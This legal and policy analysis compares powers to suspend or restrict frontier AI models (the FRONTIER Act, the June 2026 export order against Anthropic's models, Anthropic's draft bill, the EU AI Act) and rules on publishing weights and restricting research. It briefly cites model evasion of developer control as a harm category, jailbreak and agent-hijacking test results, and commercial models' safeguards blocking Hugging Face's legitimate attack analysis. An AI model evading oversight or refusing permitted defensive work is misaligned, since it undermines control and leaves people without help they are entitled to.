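The laws and bills that cover frontier developers mostly require them to report, publish and submit to audits. These duties don't stop a dangerous model, so some governments have claimed or proposed a power to halt one. The FRONTIER Act bill limits this power most carefully, with orders that expire and a duty to lift any part that safety doesn't require. When the US government restricted two models in June 2026, it used export controls, which place much weaker limits on the government's power.

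### What the Secretary of Commerce must find

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would have to find that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

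- giving help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The bill excludes risks from information already available in a similar form outside AI models. As in the *Progressive* case, the two sides would probably argue over whether combining public facts creates a new danger.

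The definition sets how large the harm must be but not how likely. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people, the Secretary would have to decide whether that chance was "material", and the bill gives no number to guide the decision.

The word "imminent" also restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to be present or close, but the disaster could be years away. A model that gives useful help to a terrorist who needs two years to build a weapon arguably poses a present risk. On that reading, the Secretary could use an emergency power against dangers slow enough to leave time for ordinary rules.

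Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to weigh a model's benefits either, so it has nothing like the fair-balance question in British proportionality cases. Elsewhere in the bill, though, outside assessors judge whether the benefits of the largest developers' models outweigh their catastrophic risks.

The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and main reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing the danger, the Secretary must apply them before making the finding, but section 8 doesn't require the department to publish any. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an outside assessor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

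### How far an order may go

An order may restrict only part of what a developer does with a model. The Secretary could bar certain groups of users, purposes or channels of access, or require specified safeguards. For example, an order could stop unverified customers from asking the model about virology without restricting vetted laboratories.

Section 8 does not require the Secretary to choose the least restrictive order that would work. If the developer could remove the danger with a fix, the order must describe that fix, but the Secretary may still issue the order. The Secretary could therefore start by suspending a whole model when a filter would have been enough.

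The rule on rescission is close to a minimum-necessary standard, but it applies only once an order is in force. The Secretary must lift an order, in whole or in part, if the model would not present an imminent catastrophic risk were the order "rescinded to that extent". For example, if the model is dangerous only because it can help with viruses, the Secretary would have to allow its use for translation and accounting again. A developer can apply for rescission and must get an answer within 14 days.

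The rule still falls short of requiring the least restrictive means, because it makes the Secretary remove surplus restrictions but not compare the burdens of those that could remain. Suppose an order both blocks virology questions and limits access to verified customers, and either restriction alone would be safe enough. The Secretary would have to lift one but could choose which. If the block on virology questions stayed, university virologists could not use the model for their work, even though verification would have protected the public equally well.

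Orders can cover development and internal use, so they can stop research inside a company. They can apply to any frontier developer, including one too small for the bill's heavier duties. They also extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them, so a professor who had independently downloaded the model's weights could probably keep using them.

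### Provisional and final orders

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of the risk. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to wait.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1, the developer has until March 11 to request a hearing. If it requests one on the last day, the Secretary must decide by April 10, and the provisional order lapses on April 15 at the latest. A final order issued on April 14 would last 90 days, until July 13. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date. A British export order has no such check, because the minister judges necessity only when making it.

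If the developer requests a hearing and the Secretary never decides, the Secretary can't issue a final order and the provisional order expires. The Secretary also can't replace it with another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. Under the nuclear secrecy rules, by contrast, data stays secret if officials do nothing.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order". The bill doesn't define adequate evidence, and the hearing officer may be someone the Secretary chose. Section 8 also doesn't specify who bears the burden of proof when a developer applies for rescission. This omission is serious because the rescission provision comes closer than any other part of the bill to a minimum-necessary standard.

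A developer can't ask a court to review the evidence for a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, so a model could be out of use for up to 45 days before any judge considers whether it is dangerous. Before the final order, courts can hear only claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It is unclear whether a developer could use this exception to argue that a particular order violates its freedom of speech.

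After that, the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can set aside a final order if it is "arbitrary" or otherwise unlawful. The test is deferential, and judges mainly ask whether the Secretary considered the relevant facts and gave a rational explanation. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

The bill is stronger on record-keeping. The Secretary must send each order to Congress within three days, report on the use of the power at least twice a year, and publish final orders with redactions.

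### The bar on using other powers

Section 8 would be the only way for a federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier developer's work on a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other federal action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. This would prevent officials from avoiding the deadlines by using a power that has none.

The bar's weakness is that it depends on the government's reason for acting. Officials who said they were worried about foreign access to a model, rather than a catastrophe, might still be able to use export controls. The bill partly addresses this by covering actions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, but a developer would then have to show that catastrophic risk was the government's real concern.

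### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". The order came in a letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic then cut off all customers' access to both models to make sure it complied.

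Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export control law to require US approval before foreign nationals could use the models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as an unprecedented use of that law. American rules already treat explaining controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. Treating every use of a model on a company's servers as a transfer of technology goes much further, because the user receives answers, not the weights or the design.

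The government acted because of a cybersecurity concern, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026). Anthropic argued that the problem was less serious than officials claimed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the government should be able to restrict dangerous technologies, but called this concern vague and blamed a misunderstanding.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports Anthropic's account that access stopped on June 12, the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and access returned on July 1. The dates don't show whether Anthropic had fixed a fault or officials had changed their minds. Without knowing that, outsiders can't judge whether the order was necessary or whether it needed to last 18 days.

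The order covered foreign doctoral students and visiting scientists in American laboratories, and their American colleagues lost access too when Anthropic cut everyone off. Many of these researchers could probably wait or use an older model, but a scientist halfway through an experiment on one of the two models could not, since results from another model wouldn't be comparable.

The restriction formally applied to only some users, but in practice it cut off everyone. A company that can't check every user's nationality may have to cut off all of them, and a partial order under section 8 could have the same result. The bill lets the Secretary restrict "categories of persons" but doesn't require anyone to check whether the developer can identify the people in those categories.

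The June order compares badly with section 8 on burden of proof, court review and expiry. Requiring approval puts the burden of proof on whoever wants access. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on dual-use exports, exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies, though constitutional claims remain possible. The accounts of the order mention no fixed end date.

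Section 8 might not have shortened the suspension, because a provisional order can also last 18 days without a court examining the evidence. But it would have required the Secretary to give a preliminary basis for the order, state the conditions for lifting it and inform Congress. If the security problem was as minor as Anthropic claimed, the Secretary would have struggled to connect it to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

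Courts sometimes look for a milder measure even when no statute tells them to. In a separate dispute in March 2026, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon from labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and halted President Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using the company's technology. According to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026), Lin wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", Anthropic's AI model. She took the breadth of the measures as a sign that they didn't serve their stated purpose. The case was easier than one over a real safety order would be, because it concerned government purchasing and the measures looked to her like punishment.

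### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act sets the same thresholds but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as theft that a model commits without human oversight.

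The larger difference is that the draft bill would not let Commerce officials halt a model themselves, even after they determined that it posed an imminent risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. They would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend it, and no other department could suspend it at all.

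Anthropic, which the bill would regulate, wrote the draft, and news of it came about four months after the government had restricted Anthropic's own models. The company therefore knew from experience how a sudden order could affect its customers, but it also had a commercial interest in making the next one harder to issue. It told Reuters that the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models".

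Critics said the draft's thresholds would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates argued the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

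The complaint about body counts applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, which has the same thresholds. An emergency power needs some threshold, and setting one at 50 deaths doesn't make it lawful to cause 40. The more important question is whether officials can use other powers below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act blocks other powers only when officials act on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so any existing power to deal with smaller harms would remain. Press accounts of Anthropic's draft describe a broader ban on suspensions by other agencies. If these accounts are right, the critics have a strong case on this point, because no federal agency could suspend a model that seemed likely to kill 40 people, or use the bill to ask a judge to suspend it.

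Another problem, at least with the FRONTIER Act, is that it counts harm by the incident. Ten separate cyberattacks that each caused $200 million in damage would cause $2 billion in total, but none would reach the threshold. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading AI companies has yet caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Officials could still use the power, since the test concerns future harm, but they would have to argue from near misses such as the Hugging Face intrusion.

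Because Anthropic's draft requires a judge's approval, a dangerous model could keep running while the judge considered the request, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a harmless model could stay suspended while its developer contested the order. Courts can act quickly, as Judge Warren did when he temporarily banned the *Progressive* article the day after the government sued. But AI agents could do great damage within a day, and Warren's order also suggests that a judge under time pressure may accept a weak case when the feared disaster is large enough. A compromise would let the Secretary act alone for a few days and then require a judge's approval, which would shorten the FRONTIER Act's 45-day gap to those few days.

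### The European Commission's power

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under Article 93, it may ask a developer to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, or to withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

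Article 93 allows the Commission to act "where necessary and appropriate". Before the Commission can ask a developer to add safeguards against a systemic risk, an evaluation must also have raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, so on its face it requires more evidence for the milder measure of adding safeguards.

The general principle of proportionality in EU law should correct this. The EU treaties forbid the Union's institutions from going further than their objectives require, so the Commission, unlike the American Secretary, would have to explain why safeguards were not enough before it demanded withdrawal. It may also hold talks with the developer first and accept binding commitments to reduce the risk instead.

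The developer can challenge the decision in the EU courts. Judges apply the proportionality test themselves but usually give the Commission wide discretion on complex technical questions. Article 93 sets no expiry date for restrictions, so a restriction could outlast the danger unless the Commission lifted it or the developer won a challenge.

The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model applies to models on the market. It does not cover research inside a company, which the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop. The European approach protects research better but gives the Commission little power to act against a model that causes harm during testing.

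The table compares the four powers. The entries for Anthropic's draft and the June order follow press accounts.

| Power | Trigger | Scope | Proof | Review | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act bill, section 8 | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | All or part of development, release or internal use | Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Department hearing first; court only after a final order | 45 days, then 90, renewable on a new finding |
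| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Same amounts of harm, from fewer causes | Release or use | Commerce must persuade a judge; standard not reported | Judge decides before any suspension | Not reported |
| US export controls, June 2026 | A disputed cybersecurity concern | Use by all foreign nationals; in practice, all customers | Approval needed for access | Very limited under the main export statute | No fixed date reported; lifted after 18 days |
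| EU AI Act, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | Availability on the EU market | Commission must justify the measure as proportionate | EU courts, after the decision | None |

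## Publishing AI papers, code and model weights

A government can order a developer to suspend a model, but the order doesn't affect copies that other people already hold. Publishing a model's weights therefore puts it largely out of reach of a suspension power like the one in the FRONTIER Act bill. Publishing papers or code gives away much less, so a rule that treats all three alike will be too strict for papers or too loose for weights. American export rules do treat them alike, because they generally don't control anything that has been published.

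### What each one gives the reader

A paper explains a method, such as a cheaper way to train a language model. A reader who wants to use the method must write a program, collect training data and pay for the computing. Published code saves the reader from writing the program, and published weights make all three steps unnecessary because they are the result of the training.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can use the model without paying to train it. Running a finished model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it, so DeepSeek's training of V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about as much computation as writing 44 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. Running such a large model still takes expensive chips, but people can rent them by the hour.

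| What the developer offers | What the user still needs | What the developer can do if people misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | A program, data and computing for training | Very little |
| Code | Data and computing for training | Stop updating it |
| Weights | Chips to run the model | Nothing about copies already downloaded |
| Access through the company's servers | An account | Add filters, change the model or close accounts |

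Weights are less useful for learning how a developer made the model. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that users can run an open-weight model on their own computers and train it further for particular tasks, but they don't necessarily get the training data. Most Chinese developers that publish weights keep their training code private, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Other scientists can study such a model but can't repeat its training to check the developer's claims.

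Neither published papers nor published model weights can be recalled. But readers of a dangerous paper still have a lot of work to do, and a government may notice them buying chips or materials. Someone with the weights has much less left to do. The developer also cannot correct a mistake after releasing the weights, because users can keep the old version and train it further to remove its safeguards. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

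### American export rules on weights

The Commerce Department's export rules exclude published information and software, so the Institute for Law & AI concludes that the department generally can't use the rules to stop anyone from publishing open-source software. The exclusion applies even to a model that is good at hacking. But the software must be available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", so weights under a licence that forbids users to pass them on might not qualify.

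In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and, as FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported, of certain closed model weights. The threshold for weights was 10^26 FLOP of training compute. The administration's concerns included the development of chemical and biological weapons and offensive hacking. The rule did not cover published weights, so it mainly guarded against companies selling or sending their private weights abroad.

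The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule remained in effect for another 18 months, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A new rule formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026, and, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, also removed the separate control on model weights. Commerce now concentrates on computing power, and requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, presented the new rule as a way to stop foreign companies from getting around the chip restrictions by renting computing abroad.

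Chip controls can limit how many copies of a published model a Chinese company runs, but they would not stop a small group that needs only a few rented chips.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic rested on a broader reading of the export rules than the Diffusion Rule did. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers as its legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows licence requirements where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The order nevertheless covered foreign nationals from every country.

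Mayer Brown also doubts that using a model over the internet is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests some legislators think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce has since lifted the order, so the court may never decide the question.

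If the department is reading the rules correctly, it can use them to stop a foreigner from querying a closed model, but generally not to stop a developer from publishing the weights of an equally capable one. The controls would then be strictest for closed models, whose developers can still filter answers and close accounts.

### China's proposed controls

In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed to require licences for exports of some model weights. Under the draft, which Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises, a developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of these tests:

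- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by October 20, when the largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Four had passed the second, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The ranking test is much vaguer, since it could cover overall performance, usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. A developer also can't know before training how its model will rank on the day of export.

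The draft exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, but is less clear about the first release. The government has mentioned "automatic authorization" for open-source technology, which suggests that publishing the weights of a very large model would need a licence, but that officials would grant it routinely. British academics have a similar problem with peer review, because the public-domain exemption applies to their work only after publication.

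ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to hurry to publish large models before the rule becomes final, which would be a bad result for a safety rule. The ministry describes safety as an aim. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that the ministry cites the risk that malicious groups could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure and government systems. But ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property.

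Since October 16, exporters have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says the transactions covered include licensing model weights to a foreign user, and it warns companies not to rely yet on the proposed concessions for open-source releases. Consultation closed on November 15, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the licensing rules as a proposal on December 3.

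| What a developer does with a very large model | United States, December 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it on the company's servers | Long treated as no export, but two models needed a licence in June 2026 | Generally no licence |
| Sends unpublished weights to a company abroad | No control specific to weights; rules on military and weapons uses still apply | Licence needed |
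| Publishes the weights for the first time | Generally no licence | Unclear, possibly an automatic licence |
| Shares weights that are already public | Generally no licence | Exempt |

### The encryption cases

An American law against publishing weights would face a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedents concern encryption software, which the government once controlled as a munition.

Daniel Bernstein created an encryption method called Snuffle as an academic project and described it in a paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Export rules required a licence, and he argued that they prevented him from teaching his method, presenting it at conferences or posting it online. In 1996 a federal district court agreed that his code was speech. The appeals court took the same view of source code in 1999 but did not extend its ruling to object code,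 the version that a machine runs. The dispute ended before the Supreme Court could consider it, so the case is not binding precedent.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software for unlocking DVDs, a third appeals court also accepted that code can be both expressive and functional, and it upheld the restriction because of what the software did.

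These cases give more protection to a programmer who explains an idea in code than to one who distributes a working tool. Mark and Scher list later cases that the government won. One court upheld the indictment of an engineer for exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions, and others upheld limits on files for making untraceable guns. The judges disagreed about whether software is speech but accepted that the government's interest in what the software could do was strong enough to justify restricting it.

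### Which AI publications the Constitution protects

Mark and Scher apply this reasoning to two possible policies: classifying AI research and requiring government approval before a developer releases a model. They favour strong controls on dangerous AI, which makes their doubts about classification more persuasive.

They argue that enforcing a classification system against private researchers would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to show that the particular paper threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In September 2025 they thought the government lacked that evidence because AI's destructive potential, unlike the atomic bomb's, had not yet been demonstrated. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 showed that AI agents can harm outsiders, but it doesn't show that publishing a training method would cause immediate harm.

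The best argument on the other side is that the born-secret system for nuclear research has survived since 1946, and that the only court to rule directly on it granted the government's request to ban publication. A judge who shared Judge Warren's view of the "disparity of risk" might do the same for an AI paper. But Warren was ruling on a specific article about a weapon that everyone knew would work. With most AI papers, it's hard to predict even whether the method will be useful in a larger model. The government could also avoid much of the problem by classifying only research that it funds and telling scientists before they accept the money, as Directive 189 requires.

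Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, but not the weights. Engineers write the algorithms in readable code and discuss them with one another, and students learn many of the same techniques in courses. Nobody discusses a trillion weights individually, and weights resemble object code because they direct a machine without explaining anything to a person.

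The comparison with object code is weaker than it looks. Nobody can read the numbers in a digital recording of a song either, but the government couldn't ban the recording for that reason. Weights are also more closely connected to speech than most software is, because a language model's main function is to produce language. Mark and Scher anticipate this second point and answer that weights don't express ideas between people. Their answer is reasonable, because weights, unlike a recording of a particular performance, contain no particular message from the developer. Still, no Supreme Court decision settles the matter, and a court might protect weights that a scientist publishes so that colleagues can test a claim.

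The claim that algorithms are safe from regulation is also doubtful. Under *Junger*, a judge would consider what training code does when someone runs it. Courts might therefore uphold a law that restricted the use of a training program regardless of the ideas it contained, even though they would strike down a ban on the paper explaining it.

Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient toward a rule requiring approval before release. If weights count as speech, the rule would need to provide clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify any refusal. The suspension power in the proposed FRONTIER Act might fall short of these requirements if officials used it to stop a publication, because a provisional order can last 45 days before a court examines the evidence.

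Courts relax these requirements for rules that don't depend on the content of speech, but a test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon depends on what the model writes. Mark and Scher accept that a court might therefore apply strict scrutiny, but cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to argue that the government could still win. In that case the Supreme Court let the government prevent an organisation from training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without proof that an attack was imminent. The precedent offers limited support because it concerned services to named groups, not publication to the whole world. The government would also lose if a less restrictive measure would work, such as removing dangerous biology from the training data.

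### How capable and how safe open-weight models are

Withholding weights only prevents harm if people can't get a similar model elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the best open Chinese models are four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. These figures appear in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, in which the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, argues for more open releases in the United States. If the estimate is right, an American company that keeps its weights private delays public access to similar cyber capabilities by about half a year.

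Half a year can be valuable if defenders use it to fix the flaws that a new model finds. The gap between closed and open models could be different in biology. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, so open models may be close behind partly because their developers can learn from closed ones. The gap might widen if American companies became better at preventing distillation.

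In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. It also found that outsiders could hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models about 12 times as often as agents built on the American models. But OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so publishing weights doesn't by itself make a model easy to hijack.

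These tests measured models as their developers released them, and developers have since replaced many of those models. For an open-weight model, it's more important to know what it can do after someone has deliberately trained away its safeguards, because a model that refuses every request for help with a weapon may still contain the relevant knowledge.

Open weights are also useful for research and defence. Scientists can examine a model's internal workings, retrain it, and keep an exact copy so that later experiments are comparable. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to an outside company. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests. Its staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model run on their own servers.

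Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models 36.5 per cent. Download figures don't show how many users were scientists, so they are a poor guide to how much research would suffer if China restricted new releases.

### Why laboratories withhold their work

American law has not generally prohibited companies from publishing model weights, so companies that keep their weights private have mostly had other reasons. The leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models, which the Manhattan Institute attributes partly to fear of distillation. A company also can't charge people to use a model they can run themselves.

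It is harder to tell whether laboratories have become more secretive about their research, because a company can publish as many papers as before but leave out details that other scientists need. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the amount of computation used to train it, citing both competition and safety. No law required OpenAI to withhold these details, so this was not a chilling effect of regulation, though it had the same result for scientists who wanted to build on the work.

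Governments can also influence a release without banning it. In June 2026, while the order against Anthropic was in force, another developer released new models first to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to Mayer Brown. The developer called this a short-term step. It concerned access to the models, not publication of their weights, but a company under the same pressure might well postpone an open release.

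China's draft could help researchers separate legal from commercial reasons for whether companies publish their models. Under the draft, a company's legal duties would change at 2 trillion weights, but its commercial reasons for publishing don't change suddenly at that size. If Chinese companies went on publishing models just below the threshold and published far fewer just above it, the rule would be the most likely cause. Researchers would also need to look at the models companies kept private, because some companies might build slightly smaller models to avoid the rule.

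### Releasing weights after an independent evaluation

AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute proposed that companies using this protection be required, in return, to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. The institute calls this a "minimally impairing" intervention in the market.

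The proposal's main advantage over licensing is that it is voluntary for companies. Nobody would need the government's permission to publish, so it should raise fewer constitutional problems and not affect universities. It would also produce more open models, which a licensing system can only permit. But a company that didn't want antitrust protection could still publish a dangerous model without any evaluation, so the proposal deals with excessive secrecy better than with reckless publication.

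It also depends on some models being both useful enough and safe enough to publish, and the institute accepts that the range of such models may be small. To attract users, an American open model has to be better than the free Chinese ones, which are only four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. A version much older than that would offer little that people couldn't already download. A newer version would attract users because it could do things no open model could do before, but an evaluator would worry about those same new abilities.

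The evaluators would have to test a model after trying to remove its safeguards, and compare it with the open models people already have. They would have good reason to be cautious, because nobody can withdraw a model that passes by mistake, whereas a developer can improve one that fails and submit it again. Companies that would rather keep their weights secret might welcome that caution, since each failed evaluation would excuse them from publishing.

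A full exemption works well for papers and most code, because readers still have to supply the data and computing, and scientists need to know they can publish without asking a lawyer. The exemption is harder to justify for the weights of a model clearly more dangerous than anything already public. Only compulsory approval would stop a developer determined to publish such a model. An approval requirement would spare almost all university research if it applied only to the largest models. But the same delay of about half a year would limit its effect unless China also restricted its developers' releases.

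## Proposals to restrict AI research itself

Laws on frontier AI mostly control large developers and the models they train, and leave scientists free to look for better training methods. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement that would ban some research into such methods outright. The draft is a hard test for a minimum-necessary standard because it includes this ban even though the researchers aim to restrict as little research as possible.

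*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until developers could build ASI safely, which might take decades. The paper acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for this.

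One part of the agreement limits computing. Member states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in American law, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would have to stay in monitored facilities. The university's 90-day training run on 500 chips falls far below the American thresholds but would be illegal under the agreement.

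### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII deals with research. It restricts "only research that would materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification of the agreement. Four kinds of work count:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation needed
- ways to train a model across scattered sites or to evade the compute limits
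- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A technical body would classify this research as controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and let the body review it. Prohibited research would have to stop, and member states could not fund, teach or publish it. The proposal cites the secrecy rules of the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, though those rules don't ban the research itself.

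The word "only" limits which research the agreement covers but not how severely the body may restrict it, so the body could prohibit a project without finding that monitoring would be inadequate. Article VIII doesn't specify who must prove that a project would "materially" advance toward ASI. The proposal's own commentary is broader than the article and calls for a ban on "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train".

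The body could also redefine restricted research and move topics between the two classes, because conditions had changed or because a researcher asked. The right to ask is useful, but the article sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't tell the body to prefer the narrower definition. The authors want this flexibility partly so that the body can restrict other approaches to AI, such as brain-inspired systems, if they begin to look dangerous.

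Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance "general cognitive capabilities". That condition is hard to apply in advance. The engineers who designed the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, tested it mainly on translation, so in 2017 their project might well have looked like application-specific work.

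### Why the authors don't rely on chip limits

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think limits on chips would fail without research restrictions. Better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year, and progress can also come in jumps. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the transformer alone was equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

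If a dangerous model took 10^24 FLOP to train, a secret project with 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of capacity would need about five years to train it. If better methods cut the requirement a hundredfold, the project would need 18 days. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates that better methods cut the requirement by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A hundredfold cut would take just over four years at the lowest estimate and less than 14 months at the highest.

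A government could respond by lowering the thresholds every year, but it would eventually have to monitor household computers. The authors doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. Their argument therefore rests partly on choosing the least restrictive means, because restricting the work of some thousands of specialists would intrude on fewer people than monitoring everyone's computer.

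### How many chips algorithm research needs

If scientists need many chips to discover better methods, controls on chips would also slow research, and a separate ban on research would add less. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computing used for experiments in the papers that introduced 36 innovations, all later used to train two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the innovations. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

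Eight H100s is half of what the draft agreement would let anyone keep unmonitored. But the study counts only published experiments, not failed ones or later tests of whether an idea works in large models. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the total used also more than doubled each year, and Barnett projects that the typical innovation of 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s. Chip limits would then restrict far more research. Part of the increase may only mean that researchers use whatever chips they have, and they might manage with fewer if they had to.

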